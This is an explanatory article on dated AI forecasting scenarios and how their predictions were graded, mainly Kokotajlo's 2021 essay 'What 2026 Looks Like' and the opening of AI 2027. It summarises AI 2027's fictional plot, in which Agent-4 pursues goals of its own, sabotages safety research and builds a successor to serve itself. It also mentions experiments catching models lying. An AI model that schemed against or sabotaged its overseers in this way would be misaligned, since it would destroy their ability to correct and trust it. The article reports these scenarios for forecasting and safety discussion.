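# Dated predictions in published AI scenarios and how they were graded

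## What is a dated AI scenario?

A dated AI scenario is a connected story about the future of artificial intelligence that assigns its events to particular years, quarters or months. As each date passes, readers can check whether the events assigned to it happened. Researchers who worry about the risks of AI began writing these scenarios around 2021, and by late 2026 enough of the dates had passed for several people, including the authors, to have compared the scenarios with what happened.

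Three works come up most often. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) narrates 2022 to 2026 year by year, and was published more than a year before ChatGPT came out. *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is closer to an argument with dates in it. Aschenbrenner argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the mental work of human experts, was plausible by 2027. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company from mid-2025, through the arrival of superhuman AI in 2027, to one of two endings.

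### Signposts, checkpoints and probabilities

People grade dated AI scenarios one claim at a time. A checkpoint is a claim in such a scenario that readers can compare with events once its date has passed, and grading means judging then whether and how far the claim came true. One checkpoint in *AI 2027* is a protest of 10,000 people against AI in Washington in late 2026. An undated signpost is an event named in advance as a sign of where AI is heading, with no date by which it must occur.

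An invented claim about airlines shows the difference. As a signpost it reads:

> We will know that AI agents have become dependable when a large airline lets one settle refund claims with no human check.

As a checkpoint in a dated scenario:

> Mid-2028: After a quiet trial over the winter, a large airline lets an AI agent settle refund claims with no human check. Two rivals follow by autumn, and call-centre unions begin to organise.

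And as a probability question with a deadline:

> There is a 35% chance that, before 1 July 2028, an airline that carries over 50 million passengers a year will let an AI agent settle refund claims with no human check.

Suppose no airline has done it by the end of 2028. The signpost has not failed, because it had no date. The checkpoint has failed, and if an airline takes the step in 2030, a grader can add that the scenario predicted it about two years too early. On a single question, the forecaster who answered 35% was neither right nor wrong, but a grader can still score her answer. The usual method is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. She scores about 0.12, and would have scored about 0.42 if an airline had acted in time.

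Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes a real forecast of this type, putting the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at around 6%. The same post gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it is unfortunate that the company made no intermediate predictions. A dated scenario consists largely of intermediate predictions, but without percentages. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges that a story picks one path through the future, and that it would be awkward to interrupt the plot with a 38% chance that the United States nationalises AGI. As a result, readers often cannot tell which events the author would bet on and which were included because the story needed something to happen that month. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded and which published *AI 2027*, tries to address this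 problem with footnotes and supplements.

Two further terms describe a forecaster's timeline, meaning when she expects a milestone. The median date is the date by which she thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The modal year is the single year she thinks most likely. Suppose she gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades. Her modal year is 2027. Her median date is the end of 2029, when the yearly chances add up to 50%.

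The title of *AI 2027* refers to a modal year, and its authors' medians were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists medians of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland as of April 2025, when *AI 2027* was published. It also rightly criticizes newspapers for comparing the old modal year with the output of a newer model run at median settings and reporting the difference as a change of mind.

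Some of the gap arose because the team did not update the story's dates. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview from August 2026, Lifland told Filan that the story's schedule was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began to write. Kokotajlo's median then moved later, but shifting the whole plot to 2028 or 2029 would have been a great deal of work.

### Writing forwards

A writer builds a dated AI scenario one year at a time, starting from the present and describing the first year in as much detail as possible. The writer then assumes that everything in that year has happened and describes what would come next in the second. Each later year builds on all the years before it, until the story reaches an ending or the writer gets stuck. *What 2026 looks like* explains this method at the top, and Kokotajlo posted the first five years of that story while he still meant to write the rest.

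The essay grew out of an online workshop on 25 and 26 June 2021, which Kokotajlo organised with Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small group that studies the future of AI. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, asked participants to write a plausible future history, let others attack the implausible parts ("Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?"), amend it and repeat. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) says to keep revising until the complaints about realism subside. Kokotajlo told Sun (2025), in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that some people, himself included, wrote timelines with dated events, while many others wrote fiction, such as a day in somebody's life in 2035. Of the two, only the timelines can be usefully graded.

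Conditioning each step on the earlier ones makes it easier to think about, but the whole scenario becomes less likely with every step. If an author gives each year's account a 50% chance of being right, assuming the earlier years were right, the chance that all five years of a five-year scenario are right is 0.5^5, or about 3%. Real scenarios make dozens of claims per year, so the chance that everything in them is right is far lower. Kokotajlo told Sun that the probability of events happening exactly as *AI 2027* describes is extremely small, and that he expects broad similarities instead.

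Lifland also described to Filan a problem with choosing the most likely event at every step. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any given month is that it won't, so an author who always writes down the best guess will produce two uneventful years. Yet the chance of at least one extraordinary event over 24 months is about 52%. The team therefore tried to include some strange events, knowing that each was improbable on its own, and Lifland suspects they included too few. This makes grading harder, because an author may have included a failed checkpoint as an example of the kind of thing that happens, without expecting that particular event.

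*AI 2027* used the same method with far more labour. Kokotajlo estimates that it took five people more than half a year of full-time work, against perhaps two months at half-time for the 2021 essay. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the one after it, and so on to an ending. *AI 2027* reports that they then discarded the draft and started again. They also collected comments from more than 100 people and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of governments and companies. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team paused for such games when the plot reached the wilder parts of 2027. In one game, the players had their AI systems build reliable lie detectors, which nobody on the team had thought of before. This changed everything else in the game, because two governments could now check whether the other side was keeping a treaty, and a president could test his own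 staff for loyalty.

Kokotajlo works forwards in time because most stories are plotted backwards from their ending. A novelist who wants a catastrophe in 2030 adds a cause in 2029 and a blunder in 2028 because the ending requires them, however unlikely they may be given what came before.

The AI Futures Project has since written *AI 2040*, a scenario that does start from a goal. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and in it the American and Chinese governments hold off superintelligence until 2040. The group says it wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before either had AI that outperformed the best human programmers, but then noticed that the technology for verifying such an agreement barely existed. It therefore added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology. Nobody should grade *AI 2040* as a forecast, because working this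 way is sensible for finding holes in a plan but poor for predicting what will happen.

Scenarios don't divide cleanly into those written forwards and those written back from an outcome. One of the two endings of *AI 2027* began from its outcome. Lifland told Filan that the team wanted to see what success would look like if they assumed it, and that they tried for a while to write a safer version of that ending but could not make it realistic. The 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* also had a direction. In a later comment below it, Kokotajlo wrote that his median for AGI at the time was about 2029, and that the trends he used as the story's skeleton already pointed to an AI takeover around 2027. Writing forwards keeps an author from changing the events of 2023 to fit a chosen 2026, but the author can still extrapolate trends they already believed in.

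Government foresight reports use the word "scenario" differently. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five plausible futures so that policymakers can test their assumptions against each one. The report does not predict which of the five will happen, so it contains little to grade.

### What the authors want from the format

The first use of a dated scenario is to test the author's own beliefs. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that a possibility that seemed crazy can turn out to consist of steps that each make sense, while one that seemed fine can have plot holes that no rewriting will fix. Writing a scenario also raises new questions. Kokotajlo's 2021 story had great numbers of people talking to chatbots, so he had to decide what a chatbot would say if asked about its feelings, which he doubts he would have thought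 about otherwise.

He also wanted something more concrete than talk of a "fast" or "slow" takeoff (the speed at which AI goes from human level to far beyond it). People may mean different things by those words, and comparing their scenarios shows where they disagree. *What 2026 looks like* quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who had also wished that someone would write a trajectory giving world GDP in every year. Shlegeris could not write a consistent one himself unless the takeoff was ridiculously fast. The essay praises the disaster stories of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but notes that they contain no dates, durations or numbers.

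Scenario authors do not offer dated scenarios as a replacement for ordinary forecasting. Kokotajlo told Collier that they complement it, and encouraged everybody to make ordinary forecasts too. *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* is Lifland's account of a 2024 workshop where participants wrote stories in five stages. It lists registering forecasts for later comparison with reality as one reason to write such stories, and adds that this has advantages and disadvantages compared with questions that resolve cleanly. The workshop partly combined the two methods by having readers of each story give their own median date for superintelligence, supposing the story had come true up to a given stage.

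*AI 2027* puts more weight on accountability. It argues that making concrete predictions, and urging critics to state theirs, lets people work out years later who was right. *AI 2027* was also meant for a wide readership, so the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, which doesn't make the predictions more accurate. A vivid story can also seem more likely than it is, to both writers and readers, as AI Futures Project acknowledges.

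When Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* in 2021, he wrote that he expected "the actual world to diverge quickly" from the story, and that he fully expected this. He had to make up a good deal to reach the level of detail he wanted, and at several points he kept an event he found implausible because he could think of nothing better. He asked anyone who later held the divergence against his judgement to produce their own story, written in 2021, that was equally detailed and more accurate.

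That is partly fair, since a vague forecast is harder to prove wrong. But almost nobody can meet that standard, because hardly anyone writes these scenarios. Kokotajlo told Sun that the *AI 2027* team's contest for rival scenarios drew about 15 entries, most of them poor. A checkpoint can also be wrong even if no competitor did better.

### Time horizon and AI R&D uplift

Several of the checkpoints and timelines in later sections depend on the time horizon, which is measured by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the AI's success rate against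 human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's model o3 at around 110 minutes, meaning that o3 should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert 110 minutes, regardless of how long the model itself runs. The paper also found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

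The measure is less precise than a figure in minutes suggests. According to METR (2026), the error bars have been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models that solve most of the tasks. A factor of two is one doubling, or about seven months of progress on the older trend. That is the uncertainty for a single model, and comparisons between models are slightly more precise. The horizon also depends heavily on the type of work, and is 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. METR also changes the task set from time to time. In January 2026 it expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and revised many of the old ones (METR, 2026), so graders have to allow for the change when a prediction was made before it.

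AI R&D uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up AI research and development. *AI 2027* calls it the AI R&D progress multiplier and counts only progress in algorithms (better methods), not growth in computing power. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier takes into account the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run, so an AI that doubles programming speed, a coding uplift of 2, produces a multiplier below 2. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current AI progress to algorithms, so a multiplier of 1.5 speeds up overall AI progress by only about a quarter if computing power keeps growing at its old rate.

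Uplift is the speed of research with AI relative to its speed without AI, and progress can still run into limits. In an example from *AI 2027*, human research halves the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 every year. A multiplier of 100 would cut the halving time to 3.65 days, but perhaps only for five to ten halvings before returns diminish and progress levels off. Nobody can run the same company twice, once with AI and once without, so estimates of uplift rely on staff surveys, small trials and judgement.

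## How accurate was the 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like"?

Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* on 6 August 2021. The best-known language model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-3, which continued a user's text and had no chat mode. The essay predicted the main technical steps in the right order, and often in the right year. It was much less accurate about chip factories, politics and the internet. Two people have gone through it claim by claim. Jonny Spicer, of the forecasting organisation Sage, graded the first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), and in 2026 Clara Collier interviewed Kokotajlo about all five years.

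### 2022 and 2023: chatbots and their revenue

In the essay's account of 2022, GPT-3 is obsolete. OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind each have a model of similar size trained on images as well as text, and have tuned these models to answer questions or to chat. The chatbots are erratic and intellectuals find them shallow, but people pay for them because they are fun. Programmers also begin to build what Kokotajlo called bureaucracies, though these aren't very useful yet. In these systems, several calls to a language model each do one part of a job. In his example, a user tells an assistant to buy a USB stick, and the assistant passes the request to a "smart buyer" component that compares prices and places the order.

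OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the essay had the right year for chatbots. Soon afterwards, Kokotajlo posted a review below *What 2026 looks like*, saying he had felt mildly bad about building the story around chatbots until he saw how people took to ChatGPT. A reader objected that GPT-3 was not really obsolete. Kokotajlo replied that there was almost no reason to use the original version any more, but admitted that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better.

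In the story's 2023, the largest models have about half a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and each takes a year and hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The hype is "insane", and investors pour money into start-ups whose products mostly don't work. Revenue still recoups the cost of training within a year or so. Collier noted that training costs did pass $100 million and that OpenAI's annualised revenue was over $2 billion by the end of 2023, which few people were predicting in 2021. The story's revenue prediction covers only the cost of training, so it can be true of a company that loses money overall.

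The essay also predicted that self-driving cars and drone delivery would make no headway in 2023. Kokotajlo cited the prediction about cars to Collier as evidence that he doesn't expect too much progress in the physical world. That prediction was only roughly right, since Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in driverless taxis in Phoenix, though on a small scale.

### 2024: model size, chips and hype

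In the essay's scenario for 2024, companies stop training bigger models and spend their money on refining existing ones. The largest training run uses about 5×10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic in a computer). In June 2024, almost three years after the essay was written, the research group Epoch AI gave the same figure as its central estimate for the largest run so far.

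Graders disagree about the accompanying prediction, "We don't see anything substantially bigger." Spicer lists it among the essay's most impressive predictions, while Collier told Kokotajlo that companies did train some bigger models that year. Both can be right, depending on what counts as "substantially" bigger.

In the essay's story, the United States and China are also in a "full-on chip battle" by 2024, with export controls and tariffs. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, therefore lists the controls as one of the essay's errors, and Collier also thinks Kokotajlo put them two years late. That seems too harsh, because the essay describes 2024 without saying when the controls began, and the two countries were fighting over chips that year.

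The prediction about the chip shortage is a clearer miss. In the story, the shortage eases in 2024 because the industry has had time to build "lots of new fabs" (chip factories) and AI has begun to help with chip design. A new shortage then starts in 2026. Collier says the shortage got worse instead, especially for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. The essay was right that chips would be scarce in 2026.

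Accounts differ on how many fabs opened. Spicer counted seven that came online between 2022 and 2024, using a Wikipedia list. Three of them seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier's impression was that nearly all the new fabs ran late and that none was in production in 2024. Kokotajlo agreed with her that he had overestimated how quickly companies could build fabs, and how much AI would help, but added that his predictions were "insufficiently quantitative to really judge how wrong or right they were". That seems right, since the essay never gives a number of fabs.

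Collier also asked Kokotajlo about the common criticism that people who expect fast AI progress may be right about software but underestimate how long it takes to build anything physical. Kokotajlo thinks this is a myth. He answered that if anything he had underestimated how quickly people would take up AI. When Collier pointed out that this was a different question, Kokotajlo said that fabs were only one example of the physical world. The failed fab prediction can't settle the matter, but it was the essay's main prediction about building something.

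The essay predicted that in 2024 people would be disappointed that the promises of the previous two years had not come true, and that user growth would slow because chatbots had already won most of the users they were going to get. Spicer puts this passage among the worst in the essay, but a reader commenting on his grading called it "completely on the money", perhaps thinking of the disappointment. Thane (2025), a commenter on the original essay, likewise credits it with predicting a relative lull in AI progress in 2024. The prediction about users was wrong. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024.

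### Propaganda and the divided internet

A large part of the essay is about politics. In the story's 2024, Russia and other governments use language models to produce propaganda cheaply. Political campaigns go further "in the lead-up to Harris' election" by training models on polling data and rewarding whatever text moves people towards a chosen opinion. Kamala Harris did run for president in 2024, which was not certain in 2021, but she lost. Social networks in the story adjust their feeds so that users post less hate speech, and chatbots gently steer users towards approved views.

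In the story, the internet has split by 2026 into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Each has its own censorship and propaganda, and most people stay inside one. Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" set of services, including an email program, a social network and a payment processor, but the services are full of bugs because the project lacks money and programmers.

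Almost none of the split that the essay predicted within the West happened. Elon Musk bought Twitter, Donald Trump founded Truth Social, and some users moved to Bluesky. But Kokotajlo told Collier that he counts the prediction as a failure because many left-wing users stayed on Twitter, now called X. He was also wrong about the cause. In the essay, AI drives people apart because it makes censorship and persuasion more effective and only large organisations can afford the best models. Kokotajlo conceded that people set up the new networks without AI driving them apart.

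The essay also predicts that chatbots from the different territories will come to hold different political opinions. According to Collier, the leading models, including Chinese ones, give much the same answers to many controversial questions, and xAI has had limited success in giving its chatbot Grok different politics. A Chinese developer told her that Communist Party views are a crude outer layer on Chinese models, and that the opinions underneath come from training data much like other developers'.

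On propaganda in general, Kokotajlo said he "basically missed this". By his account, many technology companies leaned openly to the left in moderating posts in 2021, and he assumed they would continue and use AI to do it better. Instead the practice went out of fashion, and some companies switched to supporting Trump.

Yet he isn't sure the prediction failed. The people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, so he thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted without anyone having noticed, or it could be close to nothing. If he is right, nobody can grade the claim that AI propaganda would become powerful, and an author who wants a useful checkpoint should choose something easier to observe. The prediction of four separate internets was easier to check, because anyone could have seen them, and they never formed in the West.

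### 2025: longer thinking and a board game

In the story's 2025, AI companies have lost interest in making models bigger and instead make them "run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs" before they answer. This is probably the essay's best technical prediction. Kokotajlo told Collier he got there by reasoning that once a model can predict text, the next step is to train it to write text, which gives a chatbot. Developers can then let it write notes to itself on the way to an answer, a technique now known as chain of thought, and after that have several models call on each other and check each other's work.

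In 2025, AI companies did concentrate on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and on agents built on them. "What 2026 Looks Like" was a little late on reasoning models. It predicted that in 2024, models that write notes to themselves would still wander off and produce gibberish, but OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September.

Kokotajlo was wrong about how developers would build AI agents. In his essay, the breakthrough of 2025 is an AI that plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. Developers make a large language model part of a bigger system and train that system by reinforcement learning (rewarding it when it does well) on games against a million human players. In 2026 they use the same technique to build useful assistants.

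Meta had a strong Diplomacy player, Cicero, in 2022, three years earlier than the essay predicted. Kokotajlo told Collier that it was "kind of cheating" because, as he remembers it, Cicero only matched good players who did not know they were facing an AI. If they had known, they might have tricked it into giving everything away. More importantly, Cicero did not lead to general agents. Companies trained those by reinforcement learning on maths, programming and web research, and Kokotajlo calls the part about games "totally wrong". Grading only the date of the Diplomacy prediction misses this bigger error, because in the essay everything useful that AI does in 2026 follows from that game.

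Kokotajlo did better on AI safety research. In the story, researchers set up situations in which an AI could gain by doing something treacherous, and they catch some models lying or pressing a "kill all humans" button. The press gets excited, but the results persuade few people, because with enough effort one can get a model to say almost anything, including that Islam is true. Collier says that such experiments, and arguments about what they mean, were common in 2025. Kokotajlo tried to get ChatGPT to say that Islam is true and mostly succeeded, after a lot of coaxing. The same passage also predicted that an AI would write most of a post that won over 100 points on the forum LessWrong. That prediction seems to have failed, since neither he nor Collier could remember such a post.

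The essay's figures for 2025 were too cautious. Kokotajlo wrote that between 2020 and 2025 better methods would cut the computation needed to train a given model tenfold, and that computation itself would become ten times cheaper. A model that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 would then cost ten million. He based this on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and thought he was assuming progress about 50% faster than hers. A comment below *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a review of the later scenario, quotes Alexander as saying that Cotra was close on the price of computation, but that methods improved by 200% a year rather than the 30% she assumed. The essay's tenfold gain from better methods over five years is about 58% a year. At Alexander's 200% a year, the gain would be 243-fold (3^5), about 24 times the essay's figure.

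### 2026: assistants, users and the economy

The essay's section on 2026 begins, "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned." In it, AI does all sorts of lucrative work, new products are everywhere and the stock market is "going crazy". Kokotajlo feels good about this passage and told Collier that 2026 really is the year of the assistant. The prediction came true unevenly. The essay's assistants buy toothpaste and air purifiers, but the AI Futures Project found that agents for ordinary consumers struggled to catch on in 2025. Agents for programmers took off and were a much bigger business. By September, Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year.

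In the essay, chatbots also play video games with their users and chat about them during play, and every month companies release versions that can play more games. This did not happen. Kokotajlo had changed his mind by February 2025, when he wrote below Spicer's grading that putting less emphasis on games was the main change he would make to the last two years of the story. He later told Collier he had missed that following most games requires a model to process an enormous amount of visual data, which is very expensive, and that a ChatGPT that could play Minecraft would bring OpenAI little extra revenue. He said he should have done more rough arithmetic about the business side. General models are also still slow at games. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 beat *Pokémon Red* for the first time in May 2026, taking about 112,000 steps.

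The essay predicted that "hundreds of millions of people" would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026. That was right as a minimum but probably too low, since OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone in October 2025. Kokotajlo told Collier that the true number is "already billions", but gave no source. The essay's figure also looks strange next to its own passage about 2024, in which chatbots have nearly run out of new users.

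"What 2026 Looks Like" predicted that AI's effect on economic growth would be too small to detect in 2024, and that new AI products would not have sped up world GDP growth by 2026. This seems right, since world output has kept growing by roughly 3% a year. It was also a safe prediction, because growth rarely changes much and most economists would have said the same. But it does show that Kokotajlo was not predicting dramatic change everywhere.

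### How chatbots talk about themselves

The essay ends with a long passage on what Kokotajlo called "chatbot class consciousness", after the Marxist term. In his scenario, users ask chatbots about their feelings millions of times a day. At first the answers contradict each other, which is embarrassing, so companies train their chatbots to tell a consistent story. Kokotajlo expected chatbots to talk about what is painful or pleasant for them, complain that the system is unjust, and say they long for humans and AIs to live together in a "fully automated luxury space utopia". He predicted that the story would not be a flat denial that neural networks have feelings, because users find that boring.

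In October 2023, Kokotajlo reversed this prediction. He reasoned that a few large companies controlled the best models, so there was too little competition to force them to offer the chatbots users wanted. After Anthropic published a constitution (a document describing the character it wants its Claude models to have) and xAI tried to make Grok less restrained, he wondered whether his original prediction had been right.

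By the time of his interview with Collier, Kokotajlo had judged the prediction partly right and partly wrong. The companies did begin with a flat denial, and some later moved away from it. Collier doubted that the market was the reason, because Anthropic and xAI seemed to be acting on conviction. She said Anthropic does not want Claude to insist that it has no feelings, in case that is or becomes false. Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably put too much weight on the market.

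She also brought up "spiralism", an episode in mid-2025, as the closest thing to the essay's prediction. Kokotajlo thinks it is a good example of users seeking answers that contradict the official ones. He doesn't claim to have predicted how it spread, which was through people posting those answers online and later models learning from them.

No leading chatbot campaigns for a space utopia. What happened is closer to a compromise the essay mentions only in brackets, in which companies make a chatbot tell users that questions about its feelings are speculative and controversial before it discusses them.

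### Spicer's grading

Spicer published his grading in February 2025, a few weeks before *AI 2027* came out. He listed everything in the essay's sections for 2022 to 2024 that he could reasonably treat as a prediction, even "The hype is building", and ended up with 35 predictions. He spent about an hour grading them, mostly by intuition, with a quick web search where he was unsure.

He borrowed his scale from Arb Research, a consultancy. Each prediction gets 0 for correctness if it was clearly wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was clearly right. It also gets a difficulty from 1 to 5:

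- 1: people already generally knew it
- 2: experts agreed on it
- 3: speculative, but in line with trends
- 4: ahead of the trend, or oddly detailed
- 5: prescient, with no trend to go on

His yearly results are below. The last two columns and the bottom row are recalculations from his counts.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Total | Share correct | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
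| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% | 1.34 |

The bottom row of Spicer's table lists 8 predictions as partly correct and 6 as wrong, which would bring the total to 33, but it gives the total as 35. A reader noticed the mistake but added the corrected numbers incorrectly and got 37. Spicer reports an average correctness of 1.43, while his yearly counts give 1.34. He changed several scores after showing a draft to other people, so the figures may come from different versions. These discrepancies don't change the overall result that about half the predictions were right and a fifth were wrong.

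Accuracy fell every year, as expected when each year of a story builds on the one before. The subject matter probably contributed too, since Spicer had the impression that technical predictions were more accurate than those about society, and the 2024 part of the essay has far more about society. He also found the essay too pessimistic about AI capabilities, which is consistent with its low figures for algorithmic progress.

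Spicer's other main score, the average of correctness multiplied by difficulty, is 3.37 out of 10. Dividing that by the average correctness of 1.43 gives an average difficulty of about 2.4 for the predictions that earned points. So Kokotajlo's successes were, on average, between what experts already agreed on and speculation in line with trends. Every prediction that Spicer marked as clearly wrong had a difficulty of 3 or more.

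Those ratings fit what people in the field thought in 2021. Thane found the essay "surprisingly prescient", but wondered whether a well-informed reader in 2021 would have found it a bit boring. Kokotajlo replied that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him that year that it seemed "about right". Thane then asked whether his real skill had been paying attention to the right things before others did and extrapolating in fairly basic ways. Kokotajlo answered that he knew of no better way to make unusually good predictions. Knowing in 2021 which trends mattered still took some skill.

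An hour is a short time to make 35 judgements, and at least one of them rested on a poor comparison. Spicer praised the prediction of 5×10^25 FLOP, but the model he cited in support had used about 3.5×10^24, less than a tenth as much. After a reader suggested xAI's Grok-2, at about 3×10^25, Spicer corrected his spreadsheet. The grading was also not fully independent, because Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*, was among those who commented on the draft. Lifland did not check every prediction, however, and does not endorse all the scores.

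For context, Spicer compared his numbers with those of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who scored 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for correctness times difficulty. Asimov's scores come from a 2022 project that Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned from Arb. Karnofsky explains on his blog Cold Takes that he chose Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because he wanted futurists who were not famous merely for having turned out to be right.

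We can learn little about Kokotajlo from this comparison. As Spicer points out, Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average, while the predictions in the 2021 essay came due within about three and a half years. The graders were also different. Spicer reports in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* that Arb's project took around eight person-weeks. And people took such an interest in grading Kokotajlo's essay largely because so much of it had come true, which is the kind of selection Karnofsky tried to avoid. Dividing Asimov's two scores in the same way gives an average difficulty of about 3.0 for his successes, so he was right less often than Kokotajlo, but about harder things.

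Spicer also tested whether a language model could do the work, which would make it easier to check many more forecasters. He gave the essay to OpenAI's o3-mini in short pieces and asked it twice to list the predictions, the second time showing it the ones it had already found. He accepted 23 of the 29 predictions it listed. He had overlooked two of these himself, including a prediction that the chatbot market would grow by more than 30% a year. But o3-mini also merged some predictions into one and missed others. It invented dates too, turning a sentence about China's plans for Taiwan in the 2024 section into a prediction for 2030.

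The model was worse at grading. Spicer used only the predictions for 2022 and 2023, because the model's knowledge ended in October 2023 and it could not search the web. Its correctness scores still differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. Going by his table, a program that marked every prediction for those two years as fully correct would have been off by about 0.47. The model also graded a prediction for 2030 as though the year had already passed. Spicer thought a better system with web search might reduce the difference to about 0.2.

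### "He got it all right"

Alexander gave the essay its most generous verdict, writing in April 2025 that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then adding, "Okay, not literally all." The exceptions he listed were that the export controls and the Diplomacy AI came in 2022, earlier than the essay predicted, and that the rise in AI propaganda never happened. The predictions for mid-2025 to the end of 2026 could not yet be graded.

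That list leaves out the chip shortage, which Spicer, Collier and Kokotajlo all count as a miss, and the claim that chatbots would run out of new users. Propaganda is also a much larger exception than Alexander suggests, since it takes up a good part of the essay's sections on 2024 and 2026, and the split of the internet depends on it. Alexander had helped to write *AI 2027* and was introducing it to his readers, so he had a reason to praise the earlier essay. He also dated the essay to two years before ChatGPT, but the gap was just under 16 months.

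Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that a reader who didn't know the essay's date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the previous four years. Spicer's grades roughly fit that description.

Kokotajlo's own verdict is more careful. He told Collier that events had followed the story more closely than even he had expected, and that he had "basically called" each step from text predictors to chatbots, chain of thought and agents, along with roughly when each would come. He thinks he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. His claim is fair, although the essay's vague wording sometimes makes its predictions seem more accurate. For example, "bureaucracies" could have described many ways of combining models, including ones that nobody ended up using, but a reader in 2026 will think of the ones that worked.

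## What did AI 2027 predict, and for when?

The 2021 essay stopped at 2026 and left many of its claims without numbers. *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, continues the story to superintelligence and gives figures for much of what happens along the way. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote it. Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Larsen had run the Center for AI Policy, a group that advises American policymakers, and Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he had been a part-time volunteer since October 2024. His co-authors credit him with the fun parts of the story and themselves with the boring parts. Many of the numbers that graders need are in footnotes and research supplements.

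### The story

The fictional company in the story, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but the agents fail at too many tasks to become widely used. Programmers find their agents more useful. OpenBrain builds the largest datacentres in the world and trains Agent-1, a model especially good at helping with AI research. By early 2026, Agent-1 has made the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. In mid-2026, the Chinese leadership responds by starting to merge the country's AI projects. In late 2026, AI takes some jobs and creates others, and the stock market rises 30% over the year.

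In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which it keeps for internal use, and in February China steals it. In March, copies of Agent-2 help develop Agent-3, a superhuman coder, which *AI 2027* defines as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, while being much faster and cheaper. In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and sells a smaller version of Agent-3 to the public.

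Agent-4 follows in September. It is better at AI research than any human, but its training has given it goals that differ from the company's, and Agent-3 finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government and OpenBrain set up a joint committee to decide whether the company may keep using Agent-4.

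The two endings start from that decision. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and by December Agent-5 is superintelligent and starting to win the trust of senior officials. In the slowdown ending, humans remain in control. AI 2027 warns readers not to take this ending, which was written second, as a recommendation.

AI 2027 sets its dates by the year its authors thought most likely, not by their later medians. The dates for the last milestones, in November and December 2027, apply only to the race ending. If a real company stopped using its best model in October 2027, superintelligence could fail to arrive in December without contradicting the scenario.

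### Where the numbers come from

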